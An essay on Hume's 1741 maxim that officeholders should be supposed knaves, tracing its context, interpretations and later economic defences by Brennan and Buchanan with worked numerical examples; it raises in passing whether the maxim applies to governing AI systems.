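# Hume's maxim that every officeholder should be supposed a knave, and whether it applies to AI

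## What Hume wrote and how he argued for it

According to Hume's knave maxim, people who design a government should set its rules and rival powers as if everyone who will ever hold office under it cared only for private interest. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) endorsed the maxim in a five-page essay of 1741, *Of the Independency of Parliament*, though he remarked in the same paragraph that its assumption is false of people as they really are. Economists who study constitutions now cite the essay routinely, as Farrant and Paganelli note in *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?* (2005). A similar question is whether people should govern AI systems as if those systems had no good values of their own. In both cases it helps to separate what a prudent designer should assume from what is true of those under the rules. Hume made this distinction in 1741 but did not always keep to it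 afterwards.

### Parliament and patronage in 1741

Britain had what writers of the time called a mixed government, in which the king, the House of Lords and the elected House of Commons shared power. Sir Robert Walpole had led the king's ministry for two decades and held his majority in the Commons largely through patronage. The Crown filled many paid posts, and members who voted with the ministry could expect some for themselves or their connections. Eric Schliesser's *Of Corruption and Clientelism in Montesquieu, Hume, and Adam Smith* describes how jobs for members' friends and family secured votes, and notes how complete Walpole's control was over the lucrative posts in the revenue service.

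The opposition called this corruption. Its members called themselves the country party, as opposed to the ministry's "court" party, and their best-known writer was Viscount Bolingbroke. According to Hume, Bolingbroke's *Dissertation upon Parties* holds that any degree of parliamentary dependence on the Crown infringes British liberty. The "independency" in Hume's title is the independence that the country party wanted to restore to Parliament.

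Hume thought they were wrong, or at least that they had put the question badly. Eugene Miller, who edited Hume's *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, reads the essay as a criticism of Bolingbroke's partisanship and an implicit defence of Walpole's methods, which included winning votes with jobs. People who quote only the first paragraph, with its widely quoted warning against trusting officeholders, tend to miss this context, which matters for understanding what Hume thought the maxim was good for.

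Here, a *knave* is someone who acts only for private interest whenever the rules let him. He need not be a criminal, and he is honest when honesty serves his interest. A *check* is a rule or rival power that stops an officeholder from abusing office or leaves him worse off if he does. *Separate interest* is Hume's term for what a particular body or order of men, such as the Commons or the nobility, gains for itself as distinct from the public. Much of the trouble in Hume's argument comes from the step between the private interests of individuals and the separate interests of bodies.

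### The maxim, and why it is "false in fact"

Hume begins by reporting that "political writers" have established a maxim that, in designing a government, "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with private interest as his only end. "By this interest we must govern him", they add. Instead of trying to shame or improve the officeholder, the designer arranges offices and powers so that an avaricious and ambitious man serves the public by pursuing his own interest. Otherwise, they argue, the people have only their rulers' goodwill to protect them, which is no security at all.

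Up to this point, Hume has attributed the argument to political writers ("say they"). In his second paragraph he adopts their maxim himself, calling it "a just political maxim". He then says it seems strange that a maxim should be "true in politics" when it is "false in fact".

Hume meant the second half seriously. In *Is Every Man a Knave?*, published in The Freeman, the economist Erik Matson gathers the relevant parts of Hume's moral philosophy. Hume held that people pick up one another's feelings by sympathy, come to want approval, and in time judge themselves as others would, even when nobody is looking. Someone whose character has settled this way dislikes treachery too much to commit it for profit. Hume knew that a clever man could often cheat undetected in an honest society, but he thought most people do not live that way.

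Hume argues that the maxim is right in politics because politics happens in groups, and he makes two separate observations about groups.

### Honour in a party

Hume writes that men are "more honest in their private than in their public capacity". Honour, by which he means concern for how others regard them, restrains them in private. In a party that restraint mostly disappears, because a member can count on his own side's approval for whatever advances the common cause, and "he soon learns to despise the clamours of adversaries".

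Farrant and Paganelli restate this in economic terms. Suppose a dishonest act gains a man *g* and would lose him *R* in reputation if he bore all the blame. Acting alone, he cheats only if *g* is greater than *R*. In a party of *n* members who share the blame equally, he loses only *R/n*, so he cheats whenever *g* is greater than *R/n*. If the loss of reputation is ten times the gain, honour restrains a man who acts alone but not a member of a party of more than ten. Each member then has a reason to use up the party's good name, which has become a common resource.

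The model captures half of what Hume wrote. It shows the party diluting blame, but in Hume's paragraph the party also gives praise, so a member may gain in reputation, among the people whose opinion he cares about, by an act that outsiders condemn. The motive differs too, since Hume says that men "will go greater lengths to serve a party" than they will for their private interest alone. A man who does more for his party than he would do for himself is not a knave in the sense of the maxim, and may be giving up money, time and safety.

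Hume says something similar in *Of the First Principles of Government*, another of the *Essays Moral, Political and Literary*. He observes that men in a faction will neglect honour and morality without shame to serve it, yet people are never more obstinate or more determined in their sense of justice than when their faction is formed on a point of right. He traces both to the same "social disposition of mankind". On this account, the trouble with parties comes from sociability much more than from selfishness. Matson concludes that the danger Hume saw was people acting as knaves while believing themselves righteous. Matson's example is the Jacobins of the French Revolution, who executed insufficiently radical allies in the name of the people.

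The distinction between the partisan and the knave matters to a designer because the same checks do not stop both. A salary, a fine or the hope of promotion works on a man who wants something for himself, but may do very little to one who thinks he is saving the country. The honour argument gives a reason to expect bad conduct from political bodies, but a weaker reason to expect that private interest will govern that conduct, and the maxim's proposed remedy depends on private interest governing it.

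### The majority vote

Hume's second observation is that every court or senate decides by majority vote. If self-interest sways only the majority, as Hume says it "will always do", the whole body pursues its separate interest and acts "as if it contained not one member" with any regard for the public.

Hume gives no numbers for this step, but an example shows that the effect he describes is real. Suppose that each member of a 101-member assembly is self-interested on some question with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Self-interest controls the vote if at least 51 members are self-interested. The chance of that is the sum, for *k* from 51 to 101, of C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101−*k*), where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of 101. This comes to about 98%, so an assembly in which two in five members, on average, care for the public nearly always acts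 as though none did.

The problem with this argument is that majority voting magnifies whichever disposition is more common. If the probability that a member is self-interested is 0.5, the chance of a self-interested majority among 101 members is 50%. If the probability is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the chance falls to about 2%, and the assembly almost always acts as though nobody were self-interested, even though about two members in five are. The magnification grows with the size of the assembly. At a probability of 0.55, the chance of a self-interested majority is about 84% for 101 members and about 99% for 558, the size of the House of Commons in Hume's day.

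The step therefore depends entirely on the claim in parentheses that interest always sways the majority, which Hume asserts in the final text without arguing for it. If he is right, the honest minority makes no difference under the voting rule, but whenever interest does not sway the majority, the same rule protects the public from the knaves.

One way to repair Hume's argument is to drop the assumption that members decide independently, since his point about honour was that they do not. Suppose that only 10 of the 101 members share an interest and vote together, while the other 91 have no stake and split on the merits as if by tossing coins. The ten need at least 41 of the 91 to join them by chance, which happens about 85% of the time. Hume's conclusion can thus survive with far fewer knaves than he claimed, provided that the knaves want the same thing and the honest members do not. But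 a small united group of honest members could prevail in the same way over selfish colleagues who each want something different, so the repair does not show that interest *always* wins.

The probability also depends on what the vote is about. A value well above one half is believable when every member stands to gain, as in a vote on the assembly's own privileges. But most members have no private interest in the route of a road through one county. Hume's phrase "separate interest" fits the first kind of question much better.

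### Testing each body by its separate interest

Hume derives from these observations a way to judge any constitution, "real or imaginary", that divides power among several bodies. The method is to consider each body's separate interest. If the division of power is so skilful that this interest "must necessarily, in its operation, concur with public", the government is wise and happy. If nothing checks the separate interest or directs it towards the public, Hume expects "faction, disorder, and tyranny".

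The test's attraction is that the judge doesn't have to estimate how many honest people sit in each body. Institutions outlast their members, and nobody can know the character of those who will hold office in fifty years. In another essay, which Farrant and Paganelli quote, Hume says he would be sorry to think that the stability of human affairs depended only on the "casual humours and characters of particular men".

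By the end of *Of the Independency of Parliament*, though, Hume admits an exception to the maxim. He writes that power in a pure republic lies with numerous assemblies, and that one may presume these are always nearly equal in capacity and virtue. A king or chief minister is a single person, with more or less ambition, courage and fortune than the last. An amount of power that is too great in one man's hands "may become too little in another", so no fixed allotment to the Crown will suit every holder. Hume calls this an unavoidable disadvantage of limited monarchy. The maxim therefore gives a stable answer about how much power to grant a large body, where individual differences average out, but a much less stable one for an office that one person holds.

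### Why the Commons did not take everything

Hume then applies his test to the British constitution, which seems to fail it. He imagines telling Cicero or Tacitus about a mixed government in which one order could swallow up the others whenever it liked. He thinks they would have answered that such a government would not stay mixed for long, because men are never satisfied with the power they have, and an order that can usurp the others' power will "certainly do so".

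Yet Hume says this was Britain's situation. The king could refuse assent to a law, but this power mattered so little in practice that Hume calls the royal assent "little better than a form". The king's main power was executive, but exercising it was expensive, and only the Commons could grant the money. They could attach conditions to each grant, choose when to do so, and strip the Crown of its powers one at a time. The Lords could support the Crown only as long as the Crown supported them. The Commons could therefore take as much power as they wanted, yet they left the rest of the constitution in place.

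Hume's solution is that "the interest of the body is here restrained by that of the individuals". The House as a whole would gain by taking the Crown's powers, but most of its members would lose individually, because the Crown could no longer give them offices. Hume's conclusion greatly annoyed the country party. He says that one may call the Crown's influence over members corruption or dependence, but that some degree of it is "inseparable from the very nature of the constitution" and necessary to preserve it.

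Farrant and Paganelli recognise a prisoner's dilemma here, a situation in which each member of a group does better by breaking ranks, although all would do better by holding together. In this case the group's failure to hold together protects everyone outside it, although such dilemmas are usually considered a misfortune.

Schliesser raises an obvious objection in *Of Corruption and Clientelism in Montesquieu, Hume, and Adam Smith*, which is that the members might seize the patronage as well and share it among themselves. He suggests an answer on Hume's behalf. If one majority controlled the offices, everyone outside it could expect to get nothing, perhaps for good, whereas the Crown might reward anyone now and then. Party discipline was loose, so few members could be sure of being on the winning side. The philosopher James Mill, whose *Essay on Government* appeared in 1820, was not persuaded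 that such a balance would hold. He adopted Hume's worst-case assumption about rulers and, as Farrant and Paganelli recount, concluded from it that one of the three powers would subjugate the other two. Thomas Macaulay attacked Mill with what is really Hume's argument, that two selfish parties who agree to rob a third will each be tempted to cheat on the agreement. Mill and Macaulay both assumed knavery and reached opposite conclusions, which suggests that the assumption settles little until someone specifies who can bargain with whom and whether the bargain will hold.

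The case of the Commons also shows that Hume's account of voting needs correcting. He said that when self-interest sways the majority, the assembly follows its separate interest. But in the Commons, self-interest sways the majority against the separate interest of the House. Members' private interests coincide with the separate interest of their assembly only when nobody outside it can offer them something better.

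Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* supports Hume's account of how patronage worked in Britain. Smith wrote that Parliament became willing to pay for the civil and military establishments only after ministers had distributed many of the offices among its members, though he was discussing the voting of taxes, not the danger of usurpation. Later history gives a rougher test. Reformers cut back the Crown's patronage from 1782, and over the following century the Commons in effect took over the executive, through a cabinet that had to keep its confidence. Hume had thought power would move in roughly that direction if the Crown's influence shrank too far, but the tyranny he associated with unchecked power did not follow. By then many more people had the vote and parties competed for it, which placed a check on the Commons that Hume barely considered in his essay.

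### Precaution or prediction

Readers have interpreted Hume's argument in two different ways. On the *precautionary reading*, designers assume that officeholders are knaves because wrongly trusting them would do so much harm. On the *predictive reading*, the maxim is a forecast that people who are honest when acting alone will behave like knaves in political bodies.

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule reads the maxim as a precaution. In *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, he says it is best understood as a claim about which presumption makes constitutions work well, not as a factual claim about motives. He borrows the phrase "precautionary exercise" from Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, the economists who turned Hume's remark into a formal argument about expected harm. Matson knows that argument but prefers to read the maxim as a prediction. He thinks Hume's actual reasoning, which is about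 how collective action affects judgment, often goes unnoticed. He also distinguishes it from Friedrich Hayek's suggestion, in *The Road to Serfdom*, that politics attracts and promotes the unscrupulous. Hayek was predicting who gets into office, while Hume was predicting what happens to ordinary people once they are there.

Farrant and Paganelli are harder to classify. They call Hume a worst-case theorist, which suggests they read the maxim as a precaution, but they also say that knavery describes humanity's "present depraved state", which is a factual claim. The quoted phrase does not appear in the final text of the essay. They cite it to page 609 of an edition in which the essay runs from page 42 to page 46, so it presumably comes from an earlier wording that the editor recorded at the back. If so, Hume once stated the pessimistic view of mankind more flatly and later removed the phrase,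 which would be a reason not to rely on the phrase.

The text Hume kept gives some support to both readings. The precautionary reading rests on the first paragraph, which mentions security, and on the verb "supposed". People can suppose something for a good purpose even if it is untrue, which is consistent with the words "false in fact". But when Hume explains how a false maxim can be true in politics, he says that honour fails in parties and that interest always carries the majority. These are forecasts, and he does not add that knaves are rare and very dangerous. The predictive reading therefore better fits the reasons Hume himself gives, while the precautionary reading preserves an argument that he reports from others and accepts but does little to develop.

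The essay's most emphatic prediction is that an order able to usurp power will certainly do so. This supports the forecast less than it appears to, because Hume is imagining what Cicero and Tacitus would say, and he goes on to say that experience would have proved them mistaken about Britain. He does not dispute what they say about ambition, but he denies that usurpation follows from it.

Somebody who accepts the maxim as a forecast should give it up for any institution where the forecast fails, such as a legislature with a long record of honest dealing, or an office whose holder acts alone, answers for his own conduct and belongs to no party. Somebody who accepts it as insurance doesn't have to give it up in those cases, just as a householder doesn't have to cancel a fire policy after a year without fires. The insurance still has drawbacks, and how serious they are depends partly on facts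 about people, including whether constitutions written for knaves help to make people knaves, as critics later charged.

### Two vices better than one?

Another interpretation starts from the part of the essay that defends patronage. Vermeule proposed in 2003, and Farrant and Paganelli argue at length, that Hume treats constitutions as what economists call "second-best" problems. In such a problem, some condition of the ideal arrangement cannot be met. Meeting more of the others may then take you further from the best result still available, because one fault was offsetting another.

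They take their motto from Hume's *Of Refinement in the Arts* (1752), where he warns that anyone who sets out to remove vices must remove all of them: "If you remove part, you may render the matter worse." A magistrate cannot turn every vice into a virtue. Very often he can only cure one vice with another, and should then choose the one that does society less harm. Applied to Parliament, the argument is that the members' appetite for offices is a lesser vice that holds back a greater one, the Commons' appetite for power. The country party proposed to abolish the dependence on offices but had no means of abolishing the ambition, which would then go unchecked.

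This explains the middle of the essay better than the simple idea that good checks restrain bad men. It also explains Hume's complaint that his opponents denied the Crown could ever have too little influence. He wanted a calm inquiry into how much Parliament should depend on the Crown, and he conceded that the country party might win it. A second-best argument is always about degree, since past some point the offsetting vice does more harm than the one it offsets.

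James Madison, the main architect of the American constitution, later attacked a related idea. As Zubia reports in *Beyond Hume* (2026), Madison ridiculed the proposal to encourage more parties or more inequality to create more checks. He thought this was like saying in ethics that people should promote new vices because existing ones can sometimes counteract each other. The objection does not quite apply to Hume, who was defending a vice already in place. But it shows where the argument becomes dangerous, because a minister can describe nearly any abuse as a check on another.

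Farrant and Paganelli go further, holding that Hume "relies exclusively on knavery even at the constitutional level" and that this makes him more consistent than Buchanan. Buchanan wants firm constitutional rules to restrain selfish politicians, so, they argue, he needs public-spirited people to write and enforce those rules. Hume needs no such people, because nobody wrote the British constitution; it grew out of centuries of bargaining among rival interests. Cromwell did acquire the power to take it apart and rebuild it, and Hume expected no man with such power ever to resign it or establish a free government.

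The word "exclusively" is too strong. Hume's whole solution to the puzzle of the Commons depends on his claim that the Crown's offices will always command enough votes to save the constitution "when assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house". Farrant and Paganelli quote his next sentence, on the necessity of corruption, but they leave the honest members out of their explanation of why the system holds.

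A made-up example shows how much difference those members could make. With all 558 members present, 280 votes are a majority. If every member is a knave, the Crown must give 280 of them rewards or the hope of rewards. If 100 members will defend the constitution unpaid, it must do so for only 180. The honest members then reduce the patronage the Crown needs, and they may decide whether it has enough. Hume gives no figures, so we can't tell whether he thought their help indispensable or merely useful, though "when assisted" reads more naturally as a condition than as a bonus. Either way, the system relies on both patronage and public spirit. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that an assembly acts as if it had not one public-spirited member, since such members affect the vote in his own example.

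His footnote on bribery supports the same reading. He says he is defending only the influence that arises from offices and honours at the Crown's disposal. He compares private bribery to employing spies, which is "scarcely justifiable in a good minister" and infamous in a bad one, and he says that taking the bribe is always infamous. If interest alone held the constitution together, it would be hard to see why cash should be worse than a post in the customs. One could argue, for instance, that offices are public and cash is secret, but Hume writes of honour and shame, and he evidently expected some of his readers, and some ministers, to feel them.

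Hume did hold the more modest view that a constitution cannot depend on good character throughout. He dismissed as "plainly imaginary" any plan of government that supposes a great reformation in human manners, naming Plato's *Republic* and More's *Utopia* as examples. His design relies on self-interest wherever it can and accepts help from honest people where they turn up. This position is sensible, and less austere than the opening sentence of the essay has led people to expect.

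### Before and after Hume

Hume rightly presented the maxim as received wisdom. Niccolò Machiavelli had written in his *Discourses on Livy*, published in 1531, that whoever founds a republic must presuppose that all men are wicked and will act on it whenever they have the opportunity. In America, Alexander Hamilton, later the first Treasury secretary, wrote of the "just political maxim" that every man must be supposed a knave, a line he took from this essay, as the National Constitution Center points out in its introduction to Hume's essays. Madison adopted almost all of Hume's argument about honour, observing that respect for character restrains people less as more of them share the praise or blame. In the *Federalist*, the newspaper essays of 1787–88 in support of the new constitution, he called checks and balances "auxiliary precautions" to elections and wanted "ambition" to "counteract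 ambition". Vermeule, in *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, describes this scheme as an attempt to give officials their own motive for enforcing the limits on one another. But Zubia shows that Madison also condemned the British system for putting private interest in the place of public duty, and insisted that a constitution should aim first to find wise and virtuous rulers and only then to take precautions for keeping them so. James Mill's son John Stuart Mill restated the maxim in *Considerations on Representative Government* in 1861. He wrote that constitutional government must assume that those who hold power will abuse it for their own purposes, because power naturally tends that way, even though its holders do not always give in to the tendency.

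## Theory in favour: why rules should plan for worse than average conduct

Brennan and Buchanan (1985) later supplied much of what Hume's precautionary argument lacked, in *The Reason of Rules*. They wanted to justify designing constitutions around *Homo economicus*, the rational and self-interested person of economic theory, even if real officials are often better than that. They call this person a "useful fiction" and think the factual case for him is weaker than some of their more zealous colleagues believe.

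Brennan and Buchanan defend the knave assumption partly on grounds of consistency. An economist who blames a market's failures on selfish sellers should not then assume that selfless officials will fix those failures, unless he can explain how the same people change on taking office. Brennan and Buchanan concede that this only requires him to use one model of people throughout, which he could do by assuming that sellers and officials are both fairly decent. They need other arguments to justify assuming that officials are knaves.

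### A contract written for a rogue

Suppose a woman wants a house built and must pay much of the price in advance. She asks about the reputations of several builders and hires one she believes to be honest. Yet when her lawyer draws up the contract, she treats the builder as a rogue who will cheat her whenever he can. Brennan and Buchanan see no contradiction here, because the contract exists to protect her in case he does cheat.

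They find the same reasoning in Adam Smith's remark that nobody depends on the butcher's benevolence for his supper. The butcher may well be benevolent, but the market works even if he isn't, and an economist can only show this by imagining him without any benevolence. In the same way, someone who wants to know whether a set of rules turns private interest to public use has to start with people who pursue private interest, because starting with cooperative people assumes away the problem the rules are meant to solve.

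This largely explains how Hume's maxim could be "true in politics" and "false in fact". The customer has good reasons both for what she believes about her builder and for supposing something worse when she drafts the contract. But Brennan and Buchanan say the example leaves open whether she should have a contract at all, since that depends on what the contract costs. People lend a neighbour a ladder without one, for instance. The customer also relied on her judgement of character when she chose among the builders. A constitution-maker who followed her example would draft the powers of an office as if a knave would hold it and still take care over who gets the office, which is roughly what Madison recommended.

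### Why the average official is a poor guide

How much protection is worth having depends on how much harm officials would do without it. Brennan and Buchanan argue that estimating this harm from officials' average conduct underestimates it, because losses are usually *convex*, meaning that harm grows faster than the misconduct that causes it. Twice the misconduct therefore does more than twice the harm.

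Their example is monopoly, which they present in a diagram, but simple numbers are easier to check. Suppose a town will buy *q* units of a good at a price of *p* = 10 − *q* dollars, and each unit costs 2 dollars to make. Competing firms would push the price down to 2 dollars and sell 8 units. A monopolist maximizing profit would sell 4 units at 6 dollars each. Buyers value the 4 unsold units at more than they cost to make, and the lost value is the area of a triangle, ½ × 4 × 4 = 8 dollars.

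A firm that sells *q* units causes a loss of ½(8 − *q*)². The loss is convex because each further unit the firm withholds is worth more than the one before. The buyer who misses the eighth unit would have paid at most a dollar more than its cost, while the buyer who misses the fifth would have paid 3 to 4 dollars more.

Suppose that many towns have one such firm each. Half the firms are knaves and sell 4 units, and the other half are public-spirited and sell 8, as competing firms would. Half the towns then lose 8 dollars and half lose nothing, so the average loss is 4 dollars per town. An analyst who assumed that every firm sold the average of 6 units would put the loss at only ½ × 2² = 2 dollars. Compared with an average firm, a knave does 6 dollars more harm and a public-spirited firm only 2 dollars less, so the good firms don't offset the harm done by the bad ones.

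The true figure is the *expected loss*, which is the harm from each kind of officeholder (here, each kind of firm) multiplied by that kind's probability and added up. If a share *s* of the firms are knaves, the expected loss is 8*s*. Average output is then 8 − 4*s*, so the analyst who relies on average conduct estimates the loss as ½(4*s*)² = 8*s*². His estimate is too low by a factor of 1/*s*, so his proportional error is largest when knaves are rare.

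This is a good argument for a limited amount of pessimism. Suppose the analyst wants a single model of a firm that gives the right loss. The modelled firm withholds *d* units, where ½*d*² = 8*s*, so *d* = 4√*s*. A knave withholds 4. The right model therefore lies √*s* of the way from ideal conduct to full knavery, while the average firm lies *s* of the way.

| Share of knaves | Loss if every firm were average | True expected loss | Loss if every firm were a knave | Where the right single model lies |
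|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0008 | 0.08 | 8 | 10% of the way to knavery |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.8 | 8 | 32% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 8 | 71% |

An analyst who assumes every firm is a knave makes an equally large error in the opposite direction. When one firm in ten is a knave, the average model gives a tenth of the true loss and the knave model gives ten times it. So convexity supports planning for worse than average conduct, but not Hume's full maxim.

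In their most careful statement, Brennan and Buchanan write that the appropriate model is "somewhat closer to the worst-case pole" than an average description of behaviour. A few pages later they defend a model "reasonably close" to the textbook monopolist, and they finish by quoting Hume's sentence in full. "Reasonably close" is fair in their example, where half of the firms are knaves and the right model is 71% of the way to knavery, but it would not be fair if only one firm in a hundred were a knave.

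*Modeling the individual for constitutional choice* (Kogelmann 2015) concludes that all the existing defences of *Homo economicus* fail, including one from increasing costs, and that economists who design constitutions around this model need a new defence. The numbers above support the paper's conclusion to the extent that convexity does not justify supposing that everyone is a knave. But convexity is still a reason not to rely on average conduct.

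A designer can also avoid the problem by working out the harm from each kind of official separately and adding the results, as in the calculation of 8*s*. She then needs no special pessimism, because she never averaged their conduct. She does need an estimate of *s*, which Brennan and Buchanan would say is hard to get. They point out that existing rules shape the conduct anyone can observe, so a record of good behaviour under one constitution may be a poor guide to behaviour under another.

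The argument from convexity also fails where losses are not convex. If a clerk steals from the till, each stolen dollar costs the public about a dollar, so planning for the average clerk gives the right total loss. In other cases, the first act of misconduct does most of the harm. An official who leaks a secret to one newspaper does nearly as much damage as one who leaks it to ten. If harm grows only with the square root of misconduct, and half of the officials are knaves and the rest honest, the right single model is an official only a quarter of the way from honesty to knavery, so planning for average conduct is too pessimistic. But some misconduct does little harm until it is extreme, such as an army officer's disloyalty that matters only if he attempts a coup. The right model can then be close to the knave even when knaves are rare. If all officials behave alike, planning for the average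 official gives the right total however harm grows with misconduct.

### When a check pays for itself

This does not settle whether to adopt a particular check. Brennan and Buchanan leave that to a comparison of the harms with and without it. In the basic case, a check is worth adopting when *p* × *e* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that an officeholder is a knave, *e* is the share of a knave's damage that the check prevents, *L* is the damage a knave would do without the check, and *c* is the burden the check imposes regardless of who holds the office.

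Suppose that a knave would do 1,000 units of damage, and that a check costing 10 units would prevent 80% of it. The check is worth adopting if *p*, the probability that an official is a knave, exceeds 10/800, or 1.25%, so a designer who thinks that 98 officials in 100 are honest should still adopt it. This is the most persuasive form of the precautionary reading. It depends on the check's low cost and the large possible damage, not on convexity or a low opinion of officials.

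Under the same rule, someone who took the maxim literally would set *p* at 1 and adopt any check of this strength that cost less than 800. If 5% of officials are knaves, such a check is worth only 40, so he would overpay whenever it cost between 40 and 800.

He would also add too many checks. Suppose each check costs 10 and prevents 80% of whatever damage the others let through. One check leaves 200 units of a knave's damage, two leave 40 and three leave 8. Someone certain of facing a knave should buy three, because a fourth would save only 6.4. If the probability of facing a knave is 5%, he should buy one, since a second would save 0.05 × 160 = 8 and cost 10. The expected total cost is 50 with no checks, 20 with one and 30.4 with three, so following the maxim is a mistake in this example, but a much smaller one than trusting everybody.

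Vermeule defends a rule of this kind for constitutions in general. He wants their makers to take optimal precautions, weighing the risks of acting and of not acting on the same scale. He says that Publius (the pen name used for the *Federalist* essays) and the jurist Joseph Story already held this view. Brennan and Buchanan accept that there are risks on both sides. Their example is a proposal from the early 1980s to require a balanced federal budget, which would restrain politicians who run up deficits but might also stop a far-sighted government from borrowing to steady the economy. In the rule, *c* has to include the good that the check would stop honest officials from doing. If the check also turned some honest people into knaves, *p* would not be a fixed number and the rule would need correcting.

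One defence of the full maxim doesn't depend on how likely knaves are. Farrant and Paganelli describe how the economist David Levy compared Buchanan's approach to robust statistics, whose methods limit the damage when an assumption turns out false. The corresponding rule for choosing institutions is minimax, which selects the one whose worst result is least bad. Suppose a government with wide discretion produces 100 units of benefit under public-spirited rulers and none under knaves, while a constrained government produces 80 and 60. Minimax selects the constrained government however rare knaves are, whereas expected benefit is higher under constraint only if the probability of knaves is above 25%. Minimax makes sense for a designer who has no idea how likely knaves are and could not recover from a bad result. A designer who knows that the probability is about 2% would ignore that information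 by using minimax.

### How a few self-seekers change everyone's conduct

Brennan and Buchanan also give reasons to expect knavish conduct to be more common in politics than knaves are in the population. They quote Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *De Cive* (1642) that even if the wicked are fewer than the righteous, nobody can tell them apart, so honest people have to suspect everyone and defend themselves. Brennan and Buchanan liken this to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good.

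Their illustration is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a selfish player gains one dollar by exploiting a cooperative partner, but saves twenty by protecting himself against an exploiter. Payoffs that fit their description are 10 dollars each if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 20 and the other gets 11. Suppose Anna is mildly altruistic and values each dollar her partner receives at ten cents. If her partner cooperates, she does better by cooperating too, which is worth 10 + 1 = 11 to her, than by exploiting him, which is worth 11 − 2 = 9. If her partner exploits her, cooperating is worth −20 + 1.1 = −18.9 to her and protecting herself is worth 0.

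Anna doesn't know which kind of partner she has. If she expects cooperation with probability *r*, she cooperates only when 11*r* − 18.9(1 − *r*) > 9*r*, which requires *r* to be above about 90%, matching Brennan and Buchanan's figure. If she thinks one partner in five is purely selfish, *r* is at most 80%, so she acts selfishly too. Everyone else like her does the same, even though four people in five would rather cooperate.

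The risk is greater in larger groups. If Anna deals with ten people at once and each has a 95% chance of cooperating, the chance that all ten cooperate is only about 60%, and a single exploiter may use up the gains. Brennan and Buchanan add that the others may see the exploiter prospering and demand their own share out of a sense of fairness.

The threshold is sensitive to how altruistic people are. If Anna values her partner's dollar at twenty cents instead of ten, she needs to expect cooperation from only about 78% of partners. The argument also requires that she can't tell cooperative people from selfish ones, which is more plausible for a citizen dealing with a large bureaucracy than for legislators who have worked together for twenty years. Where these conditions hold, a check that restrains the selfish fifth also makes it safe for the other four-fifths to cooperate, so it is worth more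 than the damage the knaves alone would have done. The break-even rule leaves out this extra benefit, which strengthens the case for checks. Brennan and Buchanan call public-spirited motives "delicate flowers", which may bloom only where social order doesn't depend on them.

Brennan and Buchanan also expect public office to attract the wrong people. They think competition for political power works like a government auction of a monopoly, in which the highest bidders would include whoever meant to exploit it most fully. If, hypothetically, 10% of the population were knaves and a knave were five times as likely as anyone else to seek office, knaves would make up 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%, of the candidates. How much more likely knaves really are to seek office is a question of fact, on which Brennan and Buchanan offer a presumption rather than evidence.

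They usefully add that the people who want power most may be pursuing projects that are "moral or otherwise". Citizens have reason to want checks on an official whose moral project most of them reject, even though he is not a knave. This argument covers some of the righteous partisans who worried Hume, but only if the checks work on people who seek nothing for themselves.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

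The argument so far treats the effectiveness of a check as a fixed number, which is where Farrant and Paganelli think the theory goes wrong. Buchanan liked to compare constitutional limits with physical barriers. He asked the economist Richard Musgrave, who had more faith in government, whether he would not muzzle a pet tiger in case it bit somebody, and he and Brennan wrote of putting railings along a cliff before any child has fallen off. Unlike a muzzle, which works whatever the tiger's character, a constitutional rule works only if people write it well and then enforce it, and under the theory those people must be presumed knaves too. Farrant and Paganelli quote Gordon Tullock, Buchanan's co-author on an earlier book, who objected that whatever enforces constitutional rules "is itself unbounded".

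Unconstrained knaves would write rules that favoured themselves. Each selfish person would also rather leave enforcement to others, because everybody benefits from it while the enforcer bears the burden. Farrant and Paganelli therefore say that Buchanan must rely on public-spirited people.

Suppose that a check works only if the person enforcing it is honest, and that enforcers are knaves with the same probability *p* as everyone else. The break-even condition then becomes *p*(1 − *p*) × *e* × *L* > *c*. With the earlier figures, the check is worth having whenever *p* is between about 1.3% and 98.7%. At *p* = 1 it is worthless, because nobody will enforce it. Applying the maxim to everyone therefore defeats the case for checks of this kind, while assuming a mixture of knaves and honest people leaves that case almost intact. Hume's rival powers are a partial exception, because an ambitious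 enforcer may restrain an ambitious official for selfish reasons.

Brennan and Buchanan anticipated some of this in their last chapter, where they admit that anybody who hopes for constitutional reform must "introduce elements that violate the self-interest postulate". They argue that choosing general rules demands less virtue than acting well under them. A general rule binds everybody, so the person choosing it has less chance to gain at others' expense and less need of a shared moral norm to restrain him. For example, somebody might vote for a scheme to help the poor that costs him and everyone like him 100 dollars each, yet give 50 dollars or less to a private charity with the same purpose.

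This is a reasonable answer about writing rules, at least when the people writing them can't foresee how the rules will affect them personally. It is much weaker on enforcement, because a judge or auditor deciding whether to act against a powerful minister knows what he personally stands to gain or lose.

It also doesn't explain why anyone would take the trouble to think about the rules. Dold and Petersen (2021) argue in *Stability of the liberal order, moral learning, and constitutional choice* that a self-interested citizen in a country of millions won't study constitutional questions, because doing so takes time and has almost no chance of changing the outcome. Buchanan's later answer was that citizens have an ethical obligation to take part. Dold and Petersen agree that a free society needs such an attitude, but they find his account of the institutions that would produce it vague. They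 add that, on his own theory, people's willingness to put the public first depends partly on how far they expect others to do the same. They think Buchanan needs a theory of how people learn to be moral, and they look for one in Aristotle's account of virtue.

Brennan, writing without Buchanan, gives the best reply to the problem of enforcement in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem* (2000). The Latin refers to the question of who will guard the guardians. Brennan shows that guardians who are no better than anyone else can still be useful, as long as enough people are honest.

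Brennan's model begins with one person deciding whether to trust another. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does, the other can keep his promise, which gives them 2 each, or exploit her, which leaves her with −1 and him with 3. Let *P* be the share of trustworthy people, who always keep their promises. She trusts only if 2*P* − (1 − *P*) > 0, or *P* > 1/3. Even then, exploiters earn more than honest people, so he expects honesty to decline over time until trust collapses.

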